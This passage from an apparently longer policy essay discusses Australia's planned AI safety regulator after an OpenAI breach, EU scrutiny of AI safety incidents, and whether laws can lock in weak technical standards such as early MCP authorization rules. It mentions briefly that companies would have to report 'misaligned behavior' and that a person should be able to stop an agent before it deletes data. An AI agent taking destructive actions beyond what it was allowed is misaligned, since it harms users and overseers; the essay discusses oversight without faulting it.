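On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all of its recommendations and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that companies with the most advanced models would have to meet legal standards to operate in Australia. They would have to maintain security controls during development and deployment, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents, including "misaligned behavior", to the government. Information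 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government planned "significant penalties", but the government has not yet said how large they would be.

Several of the AAIF's platinum members would have to comply, so the plan could strengthen support for some shared controls. A company can report an incident quickly only if it knows what its agent did, and an agent's actions are often spread across tools from several other companies. Compatible logs would make the reporting duty easier to meet. The plan would probably have less effect on approval prompts, unless the final standards mention them.

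For now, Australia has created a threat more than a duty. The threat is fairly credible because the government has publicly committed itself and already enforces a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. But Australia is a small market, and a company could meet its rules with special settings for Australian users. Outside Australia, the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

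These responses fit the prediction that large changes follow events that alter the fallback, but they do not confirm it yet, since no consortium has made an optional control mandatory because of them.

### Could a law freeze a weak standard?

Critics of technical regulation argue that a law can preserve a design long after engineers know of a better one. For example, if a government had made MCP's March 2025 authorization rules compulsory, many products would have had to support open client registration. MCP's maintainers deprecated that mechanism 16 months later because it was hard to secure. Companies might then have had to choose between adopting a safer design and complying with the law.

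Standards for the AI Act have taken much longer to produce than revisions to MCP. The Commission asked for standards to support the Act in May 2023 and listed the first one almost three and a half years later. In less than two years of that period, Anthropic released MCP and its maintainers published five revisions. A regulator that had to approve each revision could easily be several versions behind.

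The risk that a law becomes outdated depends on what it specifies. A rule that names a protocol version or sign-in method ages quickly. A rule that a person must be able to stop an agent before it deletes data would have made sense in 2024 and probably will in 2030, whichever protocol the products use. Liability law specifies the least, since it leaves the design entirely to the company and makes it pay for the damage.

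But general rules can be too vague to test. Responsible Care called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company decide how much, and its members did no better than other companies. Britain's password rule is much narrower, but an inspector can test it in a minute. The most practical arrangement is probably to put a stable duty in law and let a regulator update the list of accepted tests without new legislation. EU harmonised standards already work roughly this way, although their updates are slow.

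A legal minimum can also become the most that companies do. Once a device maker meets Britain's three rules, it may see less reason to follow the other ten guidelines, especially if customers assume that any legal product is safe. There is no good evidence yet on whether this has happened. The risk is greater when a national law forbids states or regulators from asking for more, because a weak compromise is then the most they can require. A company that wants the weakest rule would be better off with such a law than with none.

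Voluntary standards can freeze too. Shops kept selling WEP equipment for years after researchers had broken the protocol, and many MCP servers may keep open registration after the specification drops it. Neither change requires a legislature's permission, but an old design can survive because replacing it costs more than leaving it alone. A law with a deadline can end such delays, as the TRACED Act did for the large phone companies. The objection that laws freeze standards is therefore strongest against laws that prescribe a design in a young field, and much weaker against those that force companies to abandon a design that has already failed.
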